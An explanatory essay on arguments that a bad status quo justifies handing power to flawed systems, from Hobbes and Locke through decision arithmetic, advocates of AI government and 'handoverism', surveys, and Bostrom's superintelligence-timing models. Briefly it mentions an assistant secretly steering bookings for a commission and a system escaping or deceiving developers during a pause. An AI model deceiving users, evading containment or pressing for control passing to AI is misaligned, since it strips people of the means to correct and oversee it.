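# Arguments from a low baseline for handing power to imperfect systems

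## The argument, its parts and its arithmetic

A low-baseline argument holds that the present arrangement is already so bad that handing power to something else, even something flawed, risks little. Writers have made this argument for absolute monarchs, for revolutions and for rule by experts, and some now make it for artificial intelligence. The baseline here means what would happen if the present arrangement stayed in place, including the changes it would probably undergo, so a country with a bad government and an election next spring may have a better baseline than its present condition suggests. Delegation means giving a person, a body or a machine the authority to decide, so a minister who asks a panel for advice but decides alone has not delegated the decision.

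### Hobbes's sovereign and Locke's lions

The classic version comes from *Leviathan*, which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes published in 1651 after living through the political collapse that ended in the English Civil War. Hobbes considers what life would be like with no government at all. People are equal enough that the weakest can kill the strongest, by trickery or with help from others, so nobody is secure. Two people who want something they cannot share become enemies. Each distrusts the other and has reason to strike first, and some will fight over an insult. Hobbes counts any period when people are known to be ready to fight as war, even if no battle takes place. Nobody farms or builds, because nobody can count on keeping the result, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

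Hobbes did not believe that the whole world had ever lived like this. His most telling evidence was what happens when people who have lived under a peaceful government slide into civil war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* reconstructs the argument from there: virtually any government is better than civil war, every government short of an absolute one tends to break down into civil war, and so people ought to submit to an absolute one. The baseline is therefore a forecast. Even if a people that divides power between a king and a parliament is at peace today, Hobbes judges the arrangement by the civil war he expects from it.

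Hobbes considers the objection that an absolute ruler might do harm, and answers that the worst any government does to its people in general is "scarce sensible" beside the miseries of civil war. His reason is that self-interest limits how badly a sovereign will treat the subjects, since the sovereign's strength and glory depend on their vigour, and no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor or weak.

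The transfer is also meant to be permanent. Hobbes holds that subjects cannot lawfully change their form of government without the sovereign's permission. Nor can the sovereign forfeit power through misrule, because the subjects made their covenant with one another and the sovereign promised them nothing. Subjects who are merely governed badly therefore have no recourse. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they may resist when their lives are in danger, and their duty to obey ends when the sovereign stops protecting them, which led one contemporary, Bishop Bramhall, to call the book a "Rebell's Catechism".

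John Locke gave the best-known reply a generation later, in his Second Treatise of Government. He wrote that people who leave the state of nature by submitting to an absolute ruler guard themselves against polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". Locke names no opponent in the passage, though Mack, in *An Introduction to the Political Thought of John Locke*, finds powerful criticisms of Hobbes in the treatise.

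The image rests on an argument about force. Power does not improve anyone's character, so a man who would have been insolent in the woods will probably be no better on a throne, where he can do more damage. Locke compares exposure to the arbitrary will of 100,000 separate men with exposure to one man who commands 100,000. He judges the second far worse, because nothing assures us that the commander's will is better than anyone else's, and his force is 100,000 times greater. The subject has also given up his earlier liberty to judge and defend his own rights. Locke grants that self-interest will lead an absolute monarch to stop subjects from hurting one another, as it leads an owner to protect working animals, but this protection extends only as far as the owner's need for the animals.

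Locke also argues that people can grant power without making it unlimited. In his example, a general may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and may hang him for refusing, but cannot take a farthing of his property, because the general's authority is limited by its task. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy*, people transfer some of their rights to a government conditionally, and may resist and replace one that fails them.

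### The premises and three readings

Without its seventeenth-century setting, the argument looks like this:

1. If the present arrangement stays in place, the result will be very bad.
2. The replacement has flaws, but even its failures would leave people little worse off than that.
3. No other available course does better than both.
4. People ought to make a change that risks little and may gain a good deal.

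The argument concludes that people whose situation is bad enough ought to hand over power. Advocates tend to concentrate on how bad things are, which is usually the easiest part to establish. The conclusion depends more on the claim about how large the replacement's failures would be. Lighting a fire on the floor of a freezing house is still dangerous. Hobbes saw that he needed this claim and defended it by appealing to the ruler's self-interest. He also needed to rule out limited government as a middle course, so he insisted that divided power collapses. Locke uses his example of the lions to attack Hobbes's claim about the ruler's failures, and his example of the general to attack the rejection of limited government.

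Even when the premises are stated, "risks little" can mean that the replacement is better on average, that there is little to lose, or that only a gamble can save us. Each can be true when the others are false.

"Better on average" is a claim about expected value. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines expected utility as the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that the act will lead to it. Suppose the baseline is worth 20 on some scale of how well people's lives go. One replacement delivers 30 for certain. Another delivers 60 with a probability of 97% and −940 with a probability of 3%, which also averages 30. Judged by expected value, the two replacements are equally good, and both beat the baseline.

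Few people would be indifferent between them. They differ in variance, which is how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. The safe replacement has no variance. The dangerous one also carries a tail risk, a small chance of an outcome far worse than the typical bad one. Experience is a poor guide to tail risks. Someone who tried the dangerous replacement twenty times, with independent results, would have a 54% chance of getting 60 every time, and might reasonably conclude that it was twice as good as the safe one.

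"Little to lose" is a claim about the floor, the worst outcome a choice can lead to. If the replacement's floor is no lower than the baseline, switching cannot make things worse, and there is no need to estimate probabilities. Hobbes argues this way when he compares the worst that governments do with what happens without them, and finds the harm from governments minor by comparison. The replacement that might deliver −940 fails this test badly, even though it passes the test of averages.

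The gambler's reading applies when there is a line that must be crossed. Suppose a debtor has 20 and must pay 50 tomorrow or lose everything. Staking the 20 on a bet that pays 60 one time in ten, and otherwise nothing, returns 6 on average, so in money it is a bad bet. The debtor is still right to take it, because 20 tomorrow is worth no more than zero, so high variance is attractive. Bostrom (2026) reasons along related lines in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which likens building AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The reading depends on two demanding premises, that the baseline really ends in ruin and that no safer course is available. The debtor should not take the bet if the loan could be extended.

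Irreversibility, the degree to which people cannot undo a step or can undo it only with great difficulty or loss, matters on every reading of the argument. People often delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the objectives, the rules and the authority they have delegated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) locates the existential concern in the permanent loss of those means, and does not count dependence or a temporary loss of control as enough. By that standard, Hobbes's subjects give up almost all means of revision when they first hand power to the sovereign.

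### The break-even probability

How likely may disaster be before switching stops being worth it? Let *g* be the value of the replacement if it works, flaws included, and *b* the value of the baseline. Let disaster be worth −*L*, so that a larger *L* means a worse disaster, and let *p* be the chance of disaster after switching. The expected value of switching is then

(1 − *p*) × *g* − *p* × *L* = *g* − *p* × (*g* + *L*).

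Switching pays in expectation when this exceeds *b*. Rearranging gives the condition

*p* < (*g* − *b*) / (*g* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the highest chance of disaster at which switching still does at least as well as the baseline on average. The denominator is the distance from disaster up to success, and the numerator is the part of that distance a successful switch would gain.

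Physicians have long had a formula of this kind. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a patient with a sore throat who may have a streptococcal infection. The doctor should be indifferent between giving and withholding antibiotics at some probability of infection, and should give them at any higher probability. *The threshold model revisited* sets out Pauker and Kassirer's version, which assigns a utility to each of the four combinations of treatment and disease and finds the probability at which the two choices have equal expected utility. The formula above is the special case in which staying put has the same utility whatever happens.

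With *g* = 60, the limits come out as follows.

| Value of disaster | Highest acceptable chance of disaster, *b* = 20 | Highest acceptable chance of disaster, *b* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| −1,000 | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| −10,000 | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Moving from the middle column to the right-hand one lowers the value of the present arrangement to 0. If disaster is also worth 0, this raises the limit by 33 percentage points, and the case for switching becomes overwhelming. If disaster is worth −1,000, the limit rises by only about two points, and at −10,000 by a fifth of a point. A low baseline therefore settles the matter only when disaster would be little worse than the baseline. Everyday imperfection, which is what the phrase "imperfect system" brings to mind, enters through *g* and has a moderate effect. With *b* at 20 and disaster at −1,000, cutting *g* from 60 to 40 halves the limit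 to 1.9%.

Hobbes would object that zero is far too high a value for civil war, and he is entitled to a negative baseline. With *b* = −900 and disaster at −1,000, the limit is 91%. If the baseline is as bad as the disaster, the limit reaches 100% and people should switch at any odds. Locke's reply keeps *b* at −900 but assigns disaster a much lower value. With disaster at −10,000, the limit drops to 9.5%.

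The same formula explains why writers on AI reach such different limits. Bostrom compares 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence to 1,400 with it, counts immediate death as zero, and gets a limit of 97%. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a benevolent social planner accepts a one-off risk of extinction at an AI takeover only below 0.28%. Both figures are limits on acceptable risk, not estimates of the actual risk. In the formula's terms, Bostrom's baseline is close to disaster, while the planner's is so close to success that a successful switch gains only 0.28% of the distance from disaster to success. The limit can therefore be very low even if disaster is no worse than death, as long as people already have most of what success would give them.

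Irreversibility affects the limit through *L*, because a disaster that people can end is a smaller disaster. Suppose the values 60 and 20 are totals over a century, and each year under a bad ruler is worth −10. If nobody can remove the ruler, the century is worth −1,000 and the limit is 3.8%. If people remove the ruler after five years and restore the old arrangement, the first five years are worth −50 and the remaining 95 are worth 19, for a total of −31. The limit rises to 44%. This calculation leaves out option value, the separate benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

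All of this assumes that expected value is the right guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to that view: infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Aversion to risk lowers the limit, since someone who counts the spread of outcomes as bad in itself will refuse some gambles that break even on average. If *L* has no bound, the limit falls towards zero and the formula rules out every switch that carries any risk of disaster, which seems too strong.

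Imprecise probabilities are the more practical problem, because someone has to show that *p* is below the limit. Suppose the evidence is a run of independent trials without a disaster, long enough that it would occur less than 5% of the time if the true risk were at the limit. With the baseline at 20, a limit of 67% requires three trials, a limit of 3.8% requires 78, and a limit of 0.4% requires about 750, but a society that hands over power permanently gets only one trial.

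## The case that human government is bad enough to hand over to AI

Arguments for rule by AI usually begin with the history of human government. Bartlett (2016), in *The Case for Government by Artificial Intelligence*, calls that history "surely dismal" and considers the point too well established to need arguing. He also sets aside the question of what good government is. He spends the essay on the reasons human rulers fail and on his claim that these reasons do not apply to machines.

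Bartlett, who has written two books on the destructive habits of psychologically normal people, divides the reasons humans govern badly into cognitive and psychological ones. The cognitive reasons include that people have limited intelligence and memory, tend to make mistakes, and can't take in very complex information. He points out that most people can repeat back only five to nine unrelated numbers or names, while a national leader has to weigh conditions in some 196 countries. The psychological reasons are vested interests, emotion that reason does not control, arrogance about our own species, and what he calls political obsession. By this he means the pleasure people take in belonging to a side, in the contest of an election, and in believing that their own opinion matters. He thinks this obsession easily turns into contempt for the other side, and sometimes into war.

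The psychological half of the list is stronger. A president has files, ministries and, as Bartlett concedes, advisers who know more, so the number of items one person can hold in memory is weak evidence of what a government can handle. (He also relies on a doubtful table of American presidents' IQs.) But advisers do not remove vested interests or tribal feeling, and may well share them.

Bartlett's best argument is that an AI government would learn from its mistakes as a network of driverless cars does. When a driver dies because he failed to check for someone speeding the wrong way towards a motorway ramp, almost no other driver learns anything from it. A network of driverless cars can pass the lesson to every car at once, and nobody has to teach it again to the next generation. But everyone agrees that a fatal crash is a mistake, whereas people argue for decades over whether a war or a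 tax cut was one. A network cannot send out a correction until somebody has settled what went wrong. Bartlett sets aside the question of what good government is, so he cannot say what the AI should be correcting towards.

Bartlett writes that government by AI will have shortcomings nobody can anticipate, but he does not consider this a persuasive reason against introducing it gradually. The gradual pace matters because it lets people look at the results before handing over more power. He also ends with an alternative, in which people recognise their own limits and learn to govern themselves well without depending so heavily on machines. If they can do that, the dismal record of human government is not enough to justify handing power to AI, because the argument also needs the premise that no alternative would do better.

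### "How could AI be worse?"

Bartlett compares rulers by their abilities, whereas *Artificial Intelligence Poses No Greater Risk than Government* compares them by the harm they have done. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), an American free-market organisation, published this shorter and more sardonic essay in 2017. Its author grants that governments can do good and that anarchy is unattractive, but asks how AI could be worse than the "tyrants, homicidal maniacs, thieves, fools, and congressmen" humanity has already survived. The author answers the fear that AI will not share human values by pointing out that rulers who did share them caused bloodshed throughout history. The author also answers the fear that nobody could switch a machine off, arguing that switching off a government is nearly always messy too.

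Humanity's survival under bad rulers is poor evidence for this "little to lose" reading of the argument. Anyone able to consider the argument lives in a world that its rulers did not destroy, however close they came. Those rulers also grew old, and they depended on soldiers and taxpayers who could refuse to obey.

The essay's optimism comes from a picture of AI that has little to do with government. The author expects hundreds or even millions of AIs, free of greed and hate, to compete for people's favour and ask only for electricity. These AIs would be more like shops than rulers, because people who dislike one could go to another. A government's decisions, however, bind even the people who disagree with them. Giving that authority to a single system would remove the competition that was supposed to make AI safe.

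### Advocates in 2025 and 2026

Mo Gawdat, former chief business officer of Google X, made the boldest recent statement of this position on a popular podcast in August 2025. He expects 12 to 15 years of dystopia, with a clear decline from 2027, and he blames people for it. He argues that every technology magnifies what its users can do, and that AI will magnify the evil they do. He calls a full handover to AI "our salvation" and says human control poses greater problems than AI control (The Singju Post, *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!*, 2025). He wants AI to replace "the evil people at the top" (Burleigh, *AI is gutting workforces*, 2025). He expects leaders to hand over power in any case, because those who refuse will lose their advantage.

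Gawdat's baseline, like Hobbes's, is a forecast. He thinks human government will get worse because bad rulers will have AI, so he sees no reason to wait even in a country that is tolerable today. But this forecast creates a difficulty for his remedy, because the machines he expects to serve bad owners must at some point stop serving them. One of his examples shows how hard it would be to check whether they had stopped. He imagines an assistant that books all his travel and one day picks one airline over another because some agent earns more from the sale. He says he would not be able to catch this if he had handed over control completely.

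By 2026 the question had reached general audiences. The neuroscientist David Eagleman's podcast episode *Will It Someday Make Sense to Elect an AI President?* (2026) compares a human president, who has a party and human weaknesses, with an AI system. Pallavi Aiyar's column in The Jakarta Post, *Make way for the Al-Raj* (2026), begins with politicians whom voters despise but still elect, perhaps because they see no alternative. She explains that a democratic government is legitimate because people voted for it, whereas an AI government would have to earn legitimacy through results. Aiyar finds the idea tantalising and terrifying. She worries that nobody could explain the system's decisions, and that a fault might turn it against people.

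The word "handoverism" spread through Silicon Valley in November 2026. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) defines it as the belief that humanity should give some all-powerful AI ultimate control over the future of the species. Williams cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports this, though the figure is her own impression and she had lived in San Francisco for three weeks. The news site Axios reported that many people inside the AI company Anthropic want humanity to surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to attribute such a view to him. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes his reply that AI needs "to be governed by legitimate democratic processes".

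Many of these people are comparing a handover to AI with extinction or with other plans for AI, rather than with bad government. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man building AI at a large laboratory who told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but much better than everyone dying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes a handover but knows of only one less doomed plan, which is not to build superintelligent AI. Someone could hold either view and still think that present governments are excellent.

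### The argument at full strength

The argument from bad government is stronger than any one of these advocates makes it. Two officials, or one official on two different days, may decide the same case differently. Officials also tend to favour what they already believe, and money can influence them. Expertise helps less than we might hope. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts became more confident as their expertise rose, but no more accurate, and he could find no field in which they clearly beat even crude statistical extrapolation. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who disagreed about much else, agreed that people develop reliable intuitions only through long practice with events that follow regular patterns; long-range political forecasting offers neither the practice nor the patterns.

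A machine does not tire, and it has no relatives to favor when it awards contracts. The Albanian government appealed to this incorruptibility when it put an AI system called Diella in charge of public procurement in 2025. Auditors can also test a machine on ten thousand invented cases that differ only in the applicant's name, which they cannot do with a minister. Operators can copy a version that works well to every office in the country and correct a fault in every copy overnight.

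The case also rests on a moral premise. The political philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that a government presumptively wrongs people when it takes their liberty or property, or seriously harms their prospects, through decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. On this premise, officials wrong the public if they ignore a machine that is demonstrably more competent.

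Advocates of handing government to AI have good evidence that human judgement is flawed and that statistical methods often predict better. Today's AI is also far more capable than the formulas in the older studies. But those studies compared predictions about outcomes that somebody could later check, and governing also involves choosing what to aim for. König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, draws on the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt to argue that an AI system optimises goals somebody has already set, while democratic politics includes working out what the goals should be. A method can also predict better than experts and still be wrong most of the time when events are truly unpredictable.

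Advocates also assume that governments decide badly because they lack ability. The economist Broughel (2026) disputes this in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, arguing that as long as government agencies' incentives stay the same, more capable AI may make their justifications look better without improving their decisions. An agency that has already chosen a rule, for example, could use AI to make a more impressive case for it. Broughel is discussing agencies that use AI as a tool, so an advocate of AI rule could answer that a full handover would remove the officials and their incentives. However, the incentives of whoever builds and maintains the system would remain.

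Advocates praise the machine as both incorruptible and correctable, but these advantages conflict. Anyone who can correct the system can also corrupt it, so a briber could bribe the engineer instead of the minister. If nobody can alter the system, it is safe from bribery, but its mistakes are permanent. Auditing and correction require people to keep authority over the machine, so these advantages depend on a limited grant of power and would disappear in the complete handover that Gawdat wants. Brennan's principle does not justify a complete handover either. It binds officials only once somebody has proved the machine better, and a minister could satisfy it by taking the system's answers seriously without letting it make the final decision.

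### Who accepts it

Much of the public shares the advocates' low opinion of politicians. The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, questioned more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds for its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. The index found that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above the chatbots. Although 55% trust the chatbots, only about 34% trust the companies that build them. This lower trust in the companies matters for government because anyone who delegates to a chatbot also depends on the company that trains it.

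Few people want AI to govern, even though many think it could make better decisions than politicians. In the ninth round of its survey, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. When asked how they would most like their communities to make decisions, 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, and 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues but leaves the decision to them.

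The researchers also asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, which is the hardest claim for advocates to prove. Even then, 70.6% of participants said AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

Of the participants, 45.8% felt that their opinion counted a little or not at all in the place that mattered most to them, so contentment does not explain these answers. A simple dislike of machines does not explain them either, since only 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them, and more people preferred help from AI than from humans on questions such as how to spend local taxes. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected. People who object to having no say have little reason to welcome a better-informed ruler that still gives them no say.

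The Collective Intelligence Project recruited the survey's participants through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, so everyone needed reliable internet access. Of the participants, 67% were under 35, and the group was more urban and more digitally engaged than the world's population. The project warns that the survey is not a nationally representative poll, although its 2025 index describes the samples as representative of the globe. Such a group would probably be friendlier to AI than most people, so its refusals are stronger evidence of wider opinion than its figures on trust.

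Some polls find much more support, and their wording may account for part of it. In November 2025, Rasmussen Reports (2025) asked likely American voters aged 18 to 39 about taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI control of most public policy decisions, and 41% were in favour and 49% against. But Rasmussen Reports first told them that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of their officials and politicians, so respondents heard the first premise of the low-baseline argument just before answering.

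Surveys by IE University in Spain seem to show that about half of Europeans favour replacing members of parliament with AI. But König points out that the question combined cutting the number of members with giving their seats to an AI, so people who only wanted fewer politicians could say yes. König's own survey of 1,115 Germans, conducted before ChatGPT's release, asked separately about six uses of AI in government. Only routine administrative work scored above the midpoint of the scale, and support for letting AI make decisions instead of politicians was very low. Populists tended to oppose AI in political decisions, although they might be expected to welcome the removal of a political elite. They want politicians to carry out the will of the people, and a detached machine comes no closer to doing that.

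People also judge the baseline partly by who is in charge. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) tested this in the summer of 2024 by asking about 2,500 Americans whether they would support letting AI set the base interest rate of the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. The researchers could truthfully present Jerome Powell, then its chair, as either party's choice, because Donald Trump, a Republican, had first appointed him and Joe Biden, a Democrat, had reappointed him.

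Respondents who learned that a president of the other party had appointed Powell were more willing to give the decision to AI. DiGiuseppe and colleagues estimate that coming to see Powell as aligned with the other party raises support by over 45%. This is a complier average causal effect, which applies only to people whose view of Powell the information changed. Because others already knew the facts or ignored what they read, researchers divide the difference in support between the two groups by the difference in the share of each group that sees Powell as an opponent. If, to use invented numbers, the information changed the view of one person in five and raised support in the whole group by four points, the effect on those who changed their view would be 20 points. In the real experiment, the effect on the full sample was therefore smaller than the reported figure of over 45%.

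Powell's record and the proposed replacement were the same for everyone. Some of the reaction may be reasonable, since an appointee may favour the goals of the party that chose him, though each group heard only half of his appointment history. Setting interest rates is also a technical job that suits a machine better than most of politics does. Even so, the result weakens the case for treating public disgust with government as a measure of how badly government works. A voter's opinion of government can change at the next election while its quality stays the same, and a permanent handover would outlast the grievance that made it attractive.

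## The case for taking the risk because the default is death

In his working paper on when to launch superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes as his low baseline the fact that everyone now alive is going to die. Nobody disputes this, whereas voters disagree about how well their governments perform. The imperfect replacement is a world with superintelligence, which might cure ageing or kill everybody. The paper leaves open who would govern such a world, so it supports building superintelligent machines more directly than it supports obeying them.

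Bostrom is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. He writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. He prefers this to other critics' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette stays healthy. Without surgery, the heart patient has some months left, and the small daily risk of a fatal attack adds up. The patient may die in surgery, but a successful operation would bring many more years in better health.

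The paper counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might be born later.

### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He puts average remaining life without it at 40 years, because global life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. He assumes that a successful launch would cut everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People who faced that risk for ever would live about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

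(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

If superintelligence did not slow ageing and added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Much of the case therefore depends on a forecast about medicine.

The general formula uses yearly death rates, *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, and weights for the quality of life, *q*₀ before and *q*₁ after:

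*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

The expression above is the break-even probability, (*g* − *b*)/(*g* + *L*), with *L* set to zero, which reduces it to 1 − *b*/*g*. People who face a constant death rate *m* live 1/*m* years on average, so the baseline *b* is *q*₀/*m*₀ and success *g* is *q*₁/*m*₁. Setting *L* to zero means that the living lose only their remaining years in an extinction, and that no outcome is worse than death. Making life after the launch twice as good raises the limit from 33% to 67% in the cautious case, but only from 97.1% to 98.6% in the case with 1,400 years, where it is already close to 100%.

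Launching at the limit, a 97% risk, is hardly attractive, because people could expect 3% of 1,400 years, or 42 years, instead of 40. A critic on LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, took the figure as an acceptable risk. Bostrom answered that this reading could be highly misleading, since he meant only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that point.

### When people can wait

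A patient facing a dangerous operation may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. Bostrom's next model lets safety research remove a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Waiting has a price, because someone with 40 years left on average has a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. It is worth paying as long as another year of research adds more to the chance of success than the year takes away in ordinary deaths. Bostrom's equations put the turning point at a risk of

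*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and *p*\* is 19%. People should launch at once if the risk is lower, and otherwise wait until it has fallen that far. From a risk of 20% the wait is eight months, and from 50% it is 9.4 years.

Being able to wait therefore lowers the highest risk at which people should launch from 97% to 19%. This threshold is 3% if research removes half the risk each year, and 69% if it removes only 1% of the risk each year, because waiting then makes launching little safer.

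The quality of present life hardly affects the decision in this model. If the years before the launch were worth nothing, the threshold would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Even people with worthless lives should wait for better odds, because they would lose the 1,400 years if the launch failed. Haste is attractive because people might die before the launch. A miserable baseline is therefore a good reason to gamble eventually rather than never, but a weak reason to gamble today.

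Bostrom then changes how people value years of life. With a discount rate of 3%, a year of life ten years from now counts for about a quarter less than a year now, which reduces the value of the 1,400 years far more than that of the baseline. He also considers the case where life after the launch is twice as good. In another change, extra years lose value as they accumulate, since ten more years mean more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390. The table adds these changes one at a time. The limits in the middle column follow from his formulas, and the waits are his own results for a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

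| What people value | Highest acceptable risk if the alternative is never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all counted equally | 97% | 9.4 years |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Discounted years, with life twice as good after launch | 72% | 6.7 years |
| As above, with each extra year worth less | 61% | 8.4 years |

The 97% figure no longer holds under an ordinary discount rate, though the advice to wait several years holds under every change. But the length of the wait depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. If it removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best course from the same starting point ranges from launching at once to waiting 29 years, depending on the discount rate and the quality of later life. The adjustment for diminishing value is also shaky, because Bostrom takes it from health economics, and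 no economist has been able to study people who expect to live for centuries.

### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up between the time developers have a system capable enough to launch and the time they deploy it widely, because researchers will have a finished system to study. In his main examples, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the following year, and much more slowly after that. At those rates, researchers would remove nearly half the risk in the first 1.3 years, and waiting longer would gain little.

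Suppose superintelligence is five years away, research removes 5% of the extinction risk each year until then, and an immediate launch would carry a risk of 50%. The best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the system exists. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before launching it. People worried about extinction will welcome the pause. But when Bostrom also lets developers choose how quickly they build the system, the best plan in this example is to skip the five years and then pause for the same 1.3 years. By his figures, people would get superintelligence five years earlier, but the extinction risk at launch would be about 26% instead of 20%.

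The plan to hurry depends on the burst of progress, which Bostrom assumes but does not demonstrate. It also requires developers to keep a finished system contained while they study it. If the system could escape or deceive them during the pause, much of the danger would come before launch.

In another version, the system's risk is unknown and could be anything from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Under the best plan, the launch date depends on the test results. In the five-year example, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In an example where the system already exists and research later slows down less, good results let people launch about two years sooner on average, at a slightly higher risk. Both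 plans are better than fixing a date in advance because keeping the decision open has option value. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

Progress in ordinary medicine is also a reason to wait. In the five-year example with a starting risk of 80%, if death rates fell to the 1,400-year level by the time the system was ready, the best pause would grow from 2.2 years to 7.4, or to 22 with a discount rate of 1.5%. Bostrom says that if we became confident of a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years. Higher death rates would shorten the best pause, and he thinks near-superintelligent systems are more likely to raise death rates at first than to lower them.

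He also worries that a real pause could go wrong. It might come too early, push research into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He is least troubled by a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to work on safety, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he expects any such lead to last only a few months, and in his own models the best pause is often a year or more. A pause that long would probably require governments or international agreements, which he trusts less.

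Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Jan Kulveit, replying on LessWrong, expected people to quote it as support for acceleration anyway. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in issue 445 of his newsletter *Import AI* under the headline "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though the line below mentioned that slowing down might make sense at the very end.

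### Why the old, the sick and the poor might want it sooner

The models are based on an average person, but some people can wait longer than others. Under the threshold formula, if research removes 10% of the risk each year, someone who expects to live five more years should be willing to launch at a risk of 65%, while someone who expects 60 more years should wait until it has fallen to 13%. If the risk starts at 50%, the younger person would wait almost 13 years, and by then about nine in ten of the people who expected five more years would have died.

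Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose and many will die before the odds improve. If society gives extra weight to the interests of the worst off, as many theories of justice do, the best launch date for society as a whole also moves earlier. People in poor countries are younger on average, but Bostrom argues that this does not make up for their shorter lives. He also warns that if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may keep postponing a launch that others need.

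Bostrom considers the view that a life is full at about 70 years, so that later years add little. On that view, the old have had their share, the young have the most to lose, and the launch of superintelligence should come much later. He replies that old age seems unattractive because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

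The argument is convincing about who is harmed by delay, and people who call for a pause should have an answer to it. It is weaker as a claim about the poor, who gain from an early launch only if they receive the treatments. Bostrom leaves most questions of distribution out of the paper, and his models assume that everyone gets the longer life. Unlike a heart patient, who risks only their own life, an elderly person who accepts a 65% risk also accepts it on behalf of every child.

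### What a count of life-years leaves out

Bostrom's decision to count only the living surprised many readers because his earlier work helped found longtermism, the view that the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now. His 2003 paper showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile on an impersonal view if they make extinction less likely. On that view, the main risk of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. If the chance of that were 0.1% a year (an invented figure) and research removed 10% of the AI risk each year, the threshold for launching would fall from 19% to about 1%.

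Even a much smaller concern for the future would change the advice. One reader of the forum version of Bostrom's paper re-ran the model assuming people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and research removing 10% of it each year, the recommended wait before launch rose from eight months to 11 years. People alive today would still have a life expectancy of 1,008 years, down from 1,120, and the extinction risk at launch would drop from 19% to about 6%.

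Another critic argued that the same reasoning would have required every earlier generation to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality, since death was the default for them too. Under the simple model, medieval Europeans should have accepted any scheme with a 4% chance of giving them 1,400 years of life, even if its failure would have ended the human race.

Bostrom had already told Kulveit that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, or as his view all things considered. He treats it as one caucus in a "moral parliament", in which a person who is unsure about ethics gives some weight to several theories. In reply to the critic, he wrote that governments behave more like servants of their present citizens than like impartial guardians of everyone who might ever live. The critic accepted that governments care less about future people, but said this is very different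 from not minding extinction so long as everyone alive is happy. The critic's argument is stronger, because in the 10% test even a little concern for the future lengthens the wait from months to a decade.

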